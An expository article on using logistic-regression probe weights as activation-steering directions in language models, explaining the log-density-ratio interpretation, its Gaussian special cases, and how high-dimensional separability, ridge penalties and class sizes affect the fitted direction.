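# Logistic-regression probe weights as steering directions: the log-density-ratio reading and its limits

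## What are probes, steering directions and log-density ratios?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to estimate whether the text has some property, such as truthfulness. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs to change what it writes. Researchers often combine the two by training a probe to detect a behaviour and adding the probe's weights to the activations, in the hope of getting more of that behaviour.

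It is not obvious why weights trained to detect a behaviour should also work for steering a model. *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating the weights as the gradient of an estimated log-density ratio, which is high where activations from texts with the behaviour are common relative to those from texts without it. The paper also uses the same formula to criticise the weights for pushing every activation in the same direction.

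### Activations and contrasting texts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation and written a. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in many steering experiments, d is 4,096. An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with d dimensions, where texts that share a property may lie on the same side of the space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties that earlier work found to correspond to directions in that space.

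Most studies represent a text by the activation of its last token. Attention lets each token draw on all the tokens before it, so the last token's activation holds information from the entire text, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) points out. Zhao and colleagues add the practical reason that steering acts on each newly generated token, which is always the last one so far.

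To find out how a behaviour shows up in activations, researchers collect N+ positive activations from texts that show the wanted behaviour and N− negative activations from texts that show the unwanted one. Ideally the texts differ in nothing else. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive text is the question followed by the letter of the consenting answer, and the negative text is the same question followed by the other letter, so topic and wording cancel out. Even so, the activations always separated by whether the letter was A or B, independently of the behaviour, which shows how easily an accidental difference gets into the data.

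*Steering by Influence* (2026) has a recipe for ordinary prose that takes a neutral opening of roughly 3 to 20 words, broken off mid-sentence, and adds two alternative endings of one to six words each. The endings match in length, grammar, register and topic, but only one expresses the concept.

Such close matching is not always possible. For truthfulness, Zhao and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, expanded into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with true and false answers. For toxicity, they had no pairs and sampled 5,000 toxic and 5,000 benign comments from a public dataset. The toxic and benign comments can also differ in subject and style, and a classifier can use those differences too.

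### Steering by addition

The basic operation is one line of arithmetic, which Zhao and colleagues write as

ã = a + T·v(a)

Here a is the original activation, v(a) is the steering vector, T sets the steering strength, and ã is the activation after steering. The software adds the scaled vector to the activation at a chosen layer, and the later layers use the result to compute different probabilities for the next token. A negative T reverses the steering direction. If v(a) has length one, it gives only the direction, and |T| is the distance the activation moves.

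Steering is attractive because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights), leaves those weights unchanged, and adds little computation.

Choosing the strength is harder. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they restricted the range. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that the right strength varies substantially between concepts and even between prompts, so practitioners often generate full responses at many strengths to find one that works. The right strength also varies between models. With unit-length directions, Zhao and colleagues used values of T between 3 and 4 in Mistral-7B and between 20 and 23 in Falcon-7B.

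One difficulty is that activation scales differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore set the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length.

### The logistic-regression probe

A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit one, turns the score into a probability:

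p(positive | a) = sigmoid(θ·a + b)

The weight vector θ has one weight for each of the d numbers in the activation. The dot product θ·a multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and adding the intercept b gives a score z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts θ and b to make the probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

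Probes are popular for monitoring because they use activations the model already computes, so the only extra computation is the probe itself, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains. They can also detect a behaviour before it appears in the text. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for example, a logistic probe predicts whether a model will call an external tool. For steering, though, that study uses a different vector, the mean difference, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

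The activations to which the probe assigns a probability of one half form a flat boundary, and the weight vector θ is perpendicular to it, pointing toward the positive side. A step along θ raises the probe's score more than a step of the same length in any other direction. If the probe was trained to detect truthfulness, moving an activation along θ might therefore make the model's output more truthful. Training the probe doesn't guarantee this, because it involves only reading activations and never changing them.

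### Two early methods

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed Inference-Time Intervention, the standard example of steering with probe weights, to make LLaMA models more truthful. It works on attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. Each head produces its own output vector, which is much shorter than the full activation.

Li and colleagues ran the TruthfulQA question-and-answer pairs through the model, recorded the output of every head at the last token, and trained a separate logistic probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the K heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out examples. While the model generated text, they added the vector α·σ·θ to the output of each selected head at every new token. Here θ is the head's direction, scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along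 θ, and α is a strength common to all the heads. The factor σ makes the added vector larger in heads whose output varies more along θ.

Li and colleagues tried two steering directions, the probe's weights and the difference between the average true and average false activations. Their main results use the second, with the probes only deciding where to intervene. Later papers often describe the method as if it always steered with the probe's weights. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) is more careful and treats the "probe-weight variant" and the mean-difference variant separately.

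Panickssery and colleagues built a whole method, contrastive activation addition, on the mean difference. It involves no classifier. They subtracted the negative activation from the positive one in each pair and averaged over all the pairs, which gives the same result as subtracting one class mean from the other:

Δμ = μ+ − μ−

They then added a multiple of this vector to the full activation at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

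In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector once raised the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Other behaviours responded less. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the average probability was 0.63 without steering and fell to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. A sycophancy vector did have a clear effect on free text from the smaller 7B model. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the vector added, and warned about sugar and fat with it subtracted.

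The mean difference doesn't depend on how widely each class spreads around its mean, but a probe's weights generally do, so the two directions can differ considerably. Once computed, each direction is the same for every activation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises this in contrastive activation addition, calling it a major limitation that the method does not account for how much of the behaviour the model is already showing in a given context.

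### Densities, ratios and gradients

Suppose an activation were a single number. Activations from positive examples form a bell curve centered at 2, and those from negative examples form one centered at 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The height of a curve at a point a is the density there, which is high where examples are common and low where they are rare. We write p+(a) for the height of the positive curve and p−(a) for the height of the negative one.

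At a = 2 the positive curve is about 7.4 times as high as the negative one. At a = 1 the curves cross, and the ratio is 1. At a = 0 the ratio is 1/7.4. Taking the natural logarithm turns these ratios into 2, 0 and −2, which puts the two classes on an equal footing around zero. The result is the log-density ratio,

h(a) = log p+(a) − log p−(a)

In this example, the log-density ratio plotted against a is a straight line with slope 2. The gradient is that slope, so it is 2 everywhere, and moving any activation to the right raises the ratio.

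If the negative curve is twice as wide, the slope of h varies with a. It is still 2 at a = 0, but it is 0.5 at a = 2 and negative beyond about 2.7, because far to the right the wide negative curve falls more slowly than the narrow positive one. To raise the ratio, an activation at 0 must move right and an activation at 4 left.

In d dimensions, the gradient is a vector of d slopes, one per dimension, and it points in the direction in which h rises fastest. A steering field is a rule that assigns a direction to every point in the space. An adaptive direction is one that depends on the activation being steered, as in the second picture.

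### The claim

Zhao and colleagues use this vocabulary to bring several steering methods under one description. In their account, methods that compare positive and negative activations all estimate h in some way and then steer along its gradient. For a logistic-regression probe they give the estimate as

h(a) = θ·a + log(N−/N+)

The last term depends only on the numbers of examples, so it is the same for every activation and its gradient is zero. The gradient of the rest is θ. Steering with the probe weights would then move an activation in the direction that increases the estimated log-density ratio fastest. Dalili and colleagues state the same identity for the probe-weight variant of Inference-Time Intervention.

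Zhao and colleagues criticize linear probes because the gradient is θ at every point, so the probes yield "fixed steering vectors that cannot adapt to the activation". They write that this limits the vectors' effectiveness in complex scenarios. Their own method replaces the linear estimate of h with a nonlinear one, whose gradient changes from point to point. *WAQS* (2026) similarly uses a quadratic probe, which scores products of pairs of numbers in the activation as well as the numbers themselves.

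The log-density-ratio reading combines a mathematical identity with a judgement about practice, and either could fail while the other holds. Why should a classifier that learns only to separate two sets tell us anything about the density of each? Does the reading still hold when Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation and the TruthfulQA training split has only about 2,400 examples? Even a perfect estimate of the ratio would not settle whether its gradient is the right direction for steering, since the direction that best detects a behaviour need not be the one that best changes it, as Sadeghi and Becker stress. Increasing the ratio might also move activations away from those the model normally produces. Is the linear probe's fixed direction a defect, or does it sometimes describe the data accurately, as with the two equally wide curves? Do adaptive directions steer better than fixed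 ones in experiments, and if so, is adaptation the reason?

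## Why does logistic regression estimate a log-density ratio?

A classifier that separates two sets of activations estimates how likely each activation is to come from the positive set rather than the negative one. It does not estimate how common the activation is within either set. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a class given an observation to the probability of the observation given the class, converts the classifier's estimate into a ratio of densities.

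### From class probabilities to densities

Suppose all N+ positive and N− negative activations go into one pool, and someone draws one at random. The chance of drawing a positive example close to a point a is proportional to N+·p+(a), because it depends both on how many positive examples there are and on how densely they lie around a. For a negative example it is proportional to N−·p−(a). If the draw has landed at a, the probability that the example is positive is therefore

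p(positive | a) = N+·p+(a) / (N+·p+(a) + N−·p−(a))

The probability that it is negative has the same denominator. Dividing one probability by the other removes the denominator and gives the odds:

p(positive | a) / p(negative | a) = (N+/N−) · p+(a)/p−(a)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds(a) = h(a) + log(N+/N−)

The denominator, which is the density of the whole pool at a, cancels in the odds. If both class densities were a thousand times lower at some point, the odds there would be the same. A classifier can therefore give the ratio of the two densities but not either density alone.

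Statisticians like logistic regression because it estimates the density ratio directly. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, note that estimating each density separately and dividing suffers from the curse of dimensionality. The number of examples needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, which makes that approach infeasible with 4,096 dimensions. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) uses the same step from odds to ratios to estimate density ratios with ordinary classification and regression software.

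Logistic regression fits the log-odds directly. If p = sigmoid(z), then p/(1 − p) = e^z, so the score z is the log-odds that the probe assigns. Putting z = θ·a + b into the identity gives the probe's estimate of the log-density ratio:

ĥ(a) = θ·a + b + log(N−/N+)

This is the earlier formula with the intercept b added, and its gradient is still θ.

### Class sizes and the intercept

In the earlier example of two equally wide bell curves, h(a) = 2a − 2, so with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the ideal probe has weight 2 and intercept −2. With three negative examples for every positive one, the intercept falls by log 3 to about −3.10, but the weight stays at 2. At a = 1, where the curves cross, the probe's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The correction adds log 3 back to the intercept, which returns the estimated ratio there to 1. When the classes are the same size, as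 in the toxicity data of Zhao and colleagues, the correction is zero.

Epidemiologists have long relied on logistic regression in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit. The share of sick people in the data is therefore unrelated to the share in the population, but the estimated slopes are still consistent, which means that they approach the population values as the data grow. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021) calls this "a remarkable result" and credits it to Prentice and Pyke (1979). A single case-control study can't recover the population intercept.

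Steering data have the same design. Researchers choose how many truthful and untruthful answers to collect, so they can't infer from those counts how often the model is truthful in ordinary use. They can still recover h because they know N+ and N−, and steering requires only the slopes.

Zhao and colleagues and Dalili and colleagues both write the probe as sigmoid(θ·a), with no intercept. Dropping the intercept b from the formula doesn't affect the gradient, because b is a constant, but fitting the probe without it changes the weights, which have to compensate. In the one-number example with equal classes, the best weight without an intercept is about 1 instead of 2. Zhao and colleagues include a bias term when they fit their own nonlinear classifier. But Dalili and colleagues point out that Householder pseudo-rotation, which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, uses a probe with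 no intercept, so its boundary has to pass through the origin.

### What training has to get right

The statement that a probe's weights are the gradient of the log-density ratio combines three claims of very different strength. The first is that the log-odds of the true class probabilities equal the log-density ratio plus a constant, which holds exactly for densities of any shape wherever both are above zero. The second is that training leads to those probabilities, and the third is that a weighted sum of the activations can express their log-odds.

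Training works by minimizing the log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Consider a point where 80% of the examples are positive. If the probe gives the probability r there, its average loss is

−0.8·log r − 0.2·log(1 − r)

This loss is about 0.69 at r = 0.5, 0.50 at r = 0.8 and 0.54 at r = 0.9. Its derivative is zero only at r = 0.8, so predicting the true probability minimizes the loss, and the same holds for any other share of positives. The extra loss from predicting a different probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With unlimited examples, a classifier flexible enough to predict the true probability at every point would therefore learn to do so, and the identity would turn those probabilities into h.

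*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) proves that logistic regression with any number of classes is consistent if the model can represent the true log ratio. The paper also addresses the "density chasm" problem, which arises when two distributions are far apart. Almost any boundary between them then classifies well, and the examples provide little information about the size of the ratio.

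Classifiers trained with losses other than the log loss can also estimate density ratios. Menon and Ong trace the use of classification for this purpose to Qin (1998). They credit Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) with showing that logistic regression and two purpose-built ratio estimators all minimize a Bregman divergence, a family of error measures that includes squared error, to the true ratio. Menon and Ong extended this result to essentially every loss whose minimizer determines the class probability, including the exponential loss used in boosting.

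They also tested the estimates by training a model on 3,000 book reviews and applying it to electronics reviews. They weighted each book review by an estimated density ratio, so that those resembling electronics reviews counted more. The model ranked 15.8% of pairs of positive and negative reviews in the wrong order with equal weights, and 13.2% with weights from logistic regression. They had reduced the text to 100 dimensions, so this is decent evidence that the estimated ratios are useful in that many dimensions. But the task used the ratio's values rather than its slope, which is what steering uses.

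Menon and Ong note that all these losses are equally good given enough samples and a rich enough class of functions, but they expect neither condition to hold in practice. Linear probes are a very restricted class of functions, so they fall well short of the second condition.

### When the ratio is linear

A linear probe can represent h exactly if h is itself a weighted sum plus a constant. In terms of the densities, this means

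p+(a) = C · e^(θ·a) · p−(a)

for some constant C. The negative density can have any shape at all, with several clumps or long tails, as long as the positive density is the same shape multiplied by an exponential factor. Zhao and colleagues write that probes estimate density ratios "without strong distributional assumptions". That is right about the shape of each class. It is less convincing about how the classes are related, since a single exponential factor has to account for every difference between truthful and untruthful text.

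The best-known case is a pair of Gaussians, bell curves in d dimensions, with different means and the same covariance Σ. The logarithm of each density is

log p±(a) = −½ (a − μ±)·Σ⁻¹(a − μ±) + constant

Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, makes a deviation count for more in directions where activations rarely vary. The constant depends only on Σ, so it is the same for both classes. Multiplying out the product gives

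−½ a·Σ⁻¹a + μ±·Σ⁻¹a − ½ μ±·Σ⁻¹μ±

The first term contains a twice, which would make h curved, but it is identical for the two classes and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

h(a) = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·a − ½ (μ+·Σ⁻¹μ+ − μ−·Σ⁻¹μ−)

This is linear in a, and its gradient is

θ = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the covariances differ, the curved terms do not cancel and no linear probe can represent h exactly.

Σ⁻¹Δμ is Fisher's linear discriminant. Lee and Wang give the full formula in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, and the class proportions again appear only in the intercept. Sadeghi and Becker use the same result to argue that covariance-adjusted mean differences can replace trained logistic probes, at least when there are many examples.

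If Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that the activation's components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then Σ⁻¹Δμ equals Δμ. Zhao and colleagues use this case to fit contrastive activation addition into their account, since adding the mean difference follows the gradient of h for two Gaussians with identity covariance. A common variance other than 1 changes the vector's length but not its direction. Unequal variances or correlations generally change the direction, which is why the probe's weight vector may not be parallel to the mean difference.

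### An example with correlated activations

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with variance 1 within a class, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The negative mean is (0, 0) and the positive mean is (2, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0) and only the first number differs on average between the classes. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

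where a semicolon starts a new row. Multiplying the inverse by Δμ gives

θ = (2/0.36, −1.6/0.36) ≈ (5.56, −4.44)

The angle between θ and Δμ is about 39 degrees. The second number gets a large negative weight even though its mean is the same in both classes.

In this example h(a) = 5.56a₁ − 4.44a₂ − 5.56. The second number has a negative weight because it helps to explain the first. Within the negative class, a high first number usually comes with a high second number, so (1.5, 1.5) is an ordinary negative activation, even though its first number is closer to the positive average of 2 than to the negative average of 0. In the positive class, a first number of 1.5 is below average, so a second number of 1.5 would be unusual. The log-density ratio at (1.5, 1.5) is about −3.9, and if the classes are equally common, the probability of a positive example is 2%. At (1.5, 0) the ratio is about 2.8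 and the probability is 94%.

This correction makes the probe a much better classifier. The class means of the scores are 2 standard deviations apart along Δμ and 3.33 apart along θ, which raises accuracy at the best threshold from 84% to 95%.

In real models the angle can be larger. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a family of covariance-adjusted directions in three models. They report cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between the probe end of that family and the mean difference, or angles of roughly 63 to 76 degrees. They had fewer examples than dimensions and had to regularize the covariance, so their probe direction only approximates Σ⁻¹Δμ. Still, identity covariance is clearly a poor description of those activations.

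Linear discriminant analysis also computes the direction, but without training a classifier: it estimates the means and the covariance and inserts them into the formula. Efron (1975) compared the two methods on Gaussian data and found logistic regression typically between one half and two thirds as effective at reducing classification errors. Logistic regression does not use the Gaussian shape of the classes, so it needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

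Logistic regression loses more efficiency relative to discriminant analysis as the classes move further apart. Lee and Wang list Efron's figures for equal class sizes: it is 90% as efficient when the means are 2 standard deviations apart, 64% at 3 and 49% at 3.5. At the example's separation of 3.33, it would need nearly twice as much data. But discriminant analysis has to estimate about 8.4 million separate covariance entries in 4,096 dimensions, and its advantage depends on the Gaussian model being right.

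Lee and Wang also showed that, in the same Gaussian setting, boosting with linear functions converges to half of Σ⁻¹Δμ, and a linear support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin, converges to another positive multiple of it. After scaling to length one, all of them would produce the same steering direction. So when the shared-covariance model holds, the choice of classifier affects only how accurately one estimates that direction from limited data.

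### What a misspecified probe converges to

Real activations may not follow any of these models. If h is not linear, more examples bring the probe closer to the linear function with the lowest average log loss over the pooled data.

If we weight each activation in the pool by the probe's probability that it is positive, the weighted mean equals the positive mean, μ+. These probabilities can still be wrong in other respects.

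The loss also weights errors unequally. A small error of size δ in the log-odds adds about ½p(1 − p)δ² to the loss, which is 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) likewise notes that logistic regression prioritizes fitting the region where the probability is near one half. This is a drawback for steering, because the activations that most need to change are well inside the negative class, where small errors have little influence on the fitted direction.

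When the true log-odds are not linear, the class sizes also affect the fitted slope. *Local case-control sampling* gives an example with a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose true log-odds are −10 + 5x, with an extra 3 for x above one half. The true slope is 5 everywhere except at the jump. Logistic regression fits one straight line to the log-odds, including the jump, so its slope on the whole population is a little over 6. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the slope is about 7. The fitted probabilities can be close to right for most of the population even though the slope is wrong at nearly every point. The correction for class sizes adjusts only the intercept, so it cannot fix the slope.

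Owen (2007) studied extreme class imbalance, in which the number of negative examples grows without limit while the number of positive ones stays fixed. The intercept goes to minus infinity, but under mild conditions the weights converge to a finite vector θ. This is the θ for which reweighting the negative activations by e^(θ·a), called exponential tilting, moves their mean to the positive mean. For a Gaussian negative class, tilting by θ moves the mean by Σθ, and setting this equal to Δμ again gives θ = Σ⁻¹Δμ. For other distributions, the limit can differ from the weights a balanced dataset would give.

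A researcher can easily check a steering vector by refitting the probe with a different mix of classes and comparing the two directions. If they differ by more than sampling noise, the log-density ratio is not linear, and the direction partly depends on an arbitrary choice of how many examples of each class to collect. Agreement is weaker evidence that the ratio is linear, because some nonlinear ratios also leave the direction unchanged.

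### Fitting the ratio and fitting its slope

When h is linear, an accurate estimate of θ gives both its values and its gradient. Otherwise, a function can be close to h everywhere and still have the wrong slope. Suppose h(a) is 2a − 2 plus a small ripple, 0.05·sin(100a). The line 2a − 2 is never off by more than 0.05, but the slope of h swings between −3 and 7. A linear probe that learns this line is still a good guide to how h changes over a step much longer than the ripples. A flexible classifier can instead add ripples that aren't in the data, and its slope at a single point may then mean little.

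Dalili and colleagues acknowledge the problem for their own method, which estimates the two densities with kernels (smooth bumps centered on the stored examples). They write that connecting their steering field to the true gradient of h would require both the estimated densities and their gradients to converge to the true ones, which they do not prove. Classifiers need a similar guarantee. Menon and Ong's result does not provide one, because it concerns the values of the ratio averaged over the data.

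A linear probe's weights are most likely to be wrong along directions in which activations hardly vary. Suppose an activation has two components, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the correct weights are (2, 0). A probe with weights (2, 5) gives scores that typically differ from the correct ones by about 0.05, so its log loss is almost the same, but its direction is 68 degrees off. A researcher could not choose between the two sets of weights by accuracy alone, yet as steering vectors they would push the activation to quite different places. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the training data does not vary at all along some directions, and fitting the labels does not constrain the weights along them.

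## What do the weights estimate when there are more dimensions than examples?

A probe's weights can estimate the gradient of the log-density ratio only if some set of weights fits the data best. When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, there is usually no such set, because some hyperplane (a flat boundary) almost always separates the positive training activations from the negative ones perfectly, and logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution. The weights the software returns depend on the penalty, the units of the activations and when training stopped.

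### When a hyperplane separates the classes

Suppose there are n training activations with d dimensions each, and n is no larger than d. Finding weights that give every positive activation a score of 1 and every negative one a score of −1 means solving n linear equations in d unknowns. A solution is guaranteed, whatever the labels are, as long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others. A probe could therefore perfectly separate 2,400 activations from Llama 3.1 8B even if someone had labelled them by tossing a coin.

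Having more examples than dimensions doesn't guarantee that the classes overlap. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that Gaussian data have a sharp threshold in the ratio of dimensions to examples, d/n. Above the threshold, the probability that a hyperplane separates the classes approaches one as n and d grow, while below it the classes overlap and a finite best fit exists. With coin-toss labels the threshold is 1/2, so overlap in 4,096 dimensions requires more than 8,192 examples. Informative labels make separation easier, which lowers the threshold. When the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, even the ideal classifier is right only 78% of the time, yet the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.34, so overlap would require about 12,000 examples.

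*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from Gaussian data to the wider family of elliptical distributions. Real activations may not be elliptical either, so these numbers are only a guide. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that even below the threshold, the fitted weights need a correction before they are consistent on average.

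Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested for separation directly on six datasets, at 28 layers each. They found a separating hyperplane in 152 of the 168 cases. Some fits triggered convergence warnings, so they treat the count as a diagnostic rather than a proof.

Training data can be separable even when the classes are not far apart. In a dataset of common claims, Gao and colleagues could separate the training activations at 24 of 28 layers, yet their tuned probes classified only 72 to 75% of held-out examples correctly.

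### Weights that grow without limit

For some data sets, no finite weights minimize the log loss. In one example, the positive activations are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the negative ones are (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Weights of (c, c) give both positive activations a score of 2c and both negative ones −2c, so the average log loss is log(1 + e^(−2c)). This is 0.127 at c = 1, 0.018 at c = 2 and 0.000045 at c = 5. Every increase in c lowers the loss, so no finite value is best. Over the same three values of c, the estimated density ratio at the two positive points rises from 7 to 55 to 22,000.

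These four points come from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss, makes them grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper proves that their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training activation is as large as possible. For the four points, this direction is (1, 1).

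A correctly classified example with a large score z adds only about e^(−z) to the loss. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore account for nearly all of the remaining loss and determine nearly all of each further step. The direction of the weights approaches a weighted sum of these nearest examples, which are called support vectors.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow, so most training runs stop long before reaching it. With equal class sizes and weights that start at zero, the first step is exactly along the mean difference Δμ. The weights of a half-trained probe therefore point along neither Δμ nor the maximum-margin direction. The limit also depends on the algorithm. In one experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, ended up at a different separator.

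The maximum-margin direction need not be the gradient of any log-density ratio. Suppose we add a thousand positive activations close to (4, 1) and a thousand negative ones close to (−4, −1). The densities of both classes change greatly and the mean difference moves to about 14 degrees from the first axis, but the maximum-margin direction stays at (1, 1) because the new points are not the ones nearest the boundary. This objection is weaker in high dimensions, where it is common for every training example to be a support vector (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*).

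Changing the units gives a cleaner test. If we multiply the second coordinate by 20, as Soudry and colleagues did in the experiment with Adam, the density ratio at each activation stays the same and the slope of h along that coordinate is divided by 20, so a gradient of (1, 1) must become (1, 0.05). But the maximum-margin direction for the four rescaled points is (1.5, 10), which is about 79 degrees from (1, 0.05).

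A truly linear log-density ratio doesn't help either. Wu and colleagues assumed Gaussian activations and labels drawn from a true logistic model, with at least as many dimensions as examples. They proved that gradient descent run to convergence has unbounded log loss on new data, and that its probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. Stopping at the right time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the data grow. They chose that time using the true weights, so the proof shows that a good stopping time exists but gives no way to find it.

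### What a ridge penalty does

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)·|θ|² to the average log loss, where |θ| is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength. The log loss cannot fall below zero, and the penalty grows with the square of the length, so the sum has a single finite minimum. For the original four points, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the score at the positive activations from about 2.1 to about 5.8. The estimated density ratio there rises from about 8 to about 340, entirely because of the weaker penalty, since the data are unchanged.

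Symmetry keeps the direction at (1, 1) in that example, but in general the direction changes with λ. A very strong penalty holds the weights near zero, where the loss falls fastest along the mean difference Δμ, so the probe points that way. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction again approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, a result Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and colleagues (2004). Sadeghi and Becker give this as a reason their findings concern directions computed from a formula and not trained probes. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Wu and colleagues proved that the early-stopped and penalized directions are never more than 45 degrees apart when λ is matched to the training time.

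The ridge penalty also sets to zero any part of θ that is perpendicular to all the training activations, because that part would add to the penalty without changing any training score. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, 2,400 of them would span a random subspace, and the closest vector in that subspace to the true gradient would typically be about 40 degrees away from it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the angle may be smaller, depending on how much of the true gradient lies in directions the sample covers.

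The fitted direction also depends on the units of each coordinate. For the four rescaled points, every value of λ gives a direction between 81 and 90 degrees from the first axis. If we first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and then convert the fitted weights back to the original units, the direction is (1, 0.05), about 3 degrees from that axis. Standardizing in this way removes the effect of the units but not the correlations between coordinates. It also makes penalties comparable between models. Without it, given the activation variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured, a λ that is severe for their Llama model would be negligible for their Gemma model.

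### The RAPTOR probe

Gao and colleagues built their method, a "ridge-adaptive logistic probe", around the choice of λ. They standardize the activations, fit a probe for each of 100 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and keep the penalty that gives the highest validation accuracy. They then refit on the training and validation data together, convert the weights back to the original units and scale them to length one.

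They compared five methods on six models and six datasets, choosing the best layer for each by validation accuracy and repeating everything with five random splits. They measured directional stability separately, on three of the models, by fitting each method 20 times with a fifth of the training data left out and averaging the cosines between the resulting directions. An average of 1 means all 20 directions lie along the same line.

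| Method | Mean held-out accuracy | Median directional stability |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR (tuned ridge penalty) | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| xRFM (nonlinear) | 86.4% | 0.70 |
| Gaussian concept subspace | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, preset penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning the penalty raises accuracy by about three percentage points and makes the direction more stable, which is good evidence that a default penalty is a poor choice. The mean difference is the most stable direction but the least accurate. Stability is therefore not a sufficient reason to trust a direction, since a researcher can always get more of it by raising the penalty. These figures also overstate the stability of every method, because two training sets that each omit a random fifth of the data still share most of their examples.

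Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each activation falls. Multiplying the weights and intercept by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but multiplies the estimated log-density ratio by ten, so a penalty chosen for accuracy may not give a good estimate of the ratio. This scaling doesn't affect steering with a unit vector, which discards the length of the weights. But Gao and colleagues also use the probe to set the steering strength. They push each activation just far enough for the probe's probability to reach 0.9999, so an overconfident probe results in a shorter push.

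Their theoretical analysis uses an idealized model in which activations are Gaussian with independent coordinates and a true weight vector generates the labels. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the fitted weights split into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. The cosine between the fitted and true directions approaches

α / √(α² + σ²)

The penalty and the ratio n/d determine α and σ. Accuracy can rise and then fall as the penalty grows. If two probes are trained on separate samples, their parts perpendicular to the true direction are nearly unrelated, so the cosine between the probes is about α²/(α² + σ²), the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction. For example, if the cosine between two such probes is 0.81, each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the true direction, an angle of about 26 degrees.

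This would be a useful rule because nobody can observe the true direction in a language model, but Gao and colleagues tested the theory only on accuracy. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they varied the number of examples and compared a prediction based on the theory with the measured accuracy. The median rank correlation was 0.86, using whichever penalty gave the highest correlation in each case. They kept the dimension fixed in each comparison, so the results don't show whether accuracy depends on n/d or on n alone.

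### Classes that barely overlap

Enough data would fix the problems caused by high dimension, but ratio estimates can also fail in one dimension with thousands of examples. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, fitted a one-parameter model to the ratio between a standard normal distribution and one a million times narrower. The model could represent the true ratio exactly, yet with 10,000 samples the best fit was far from it. Over the range they tried, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

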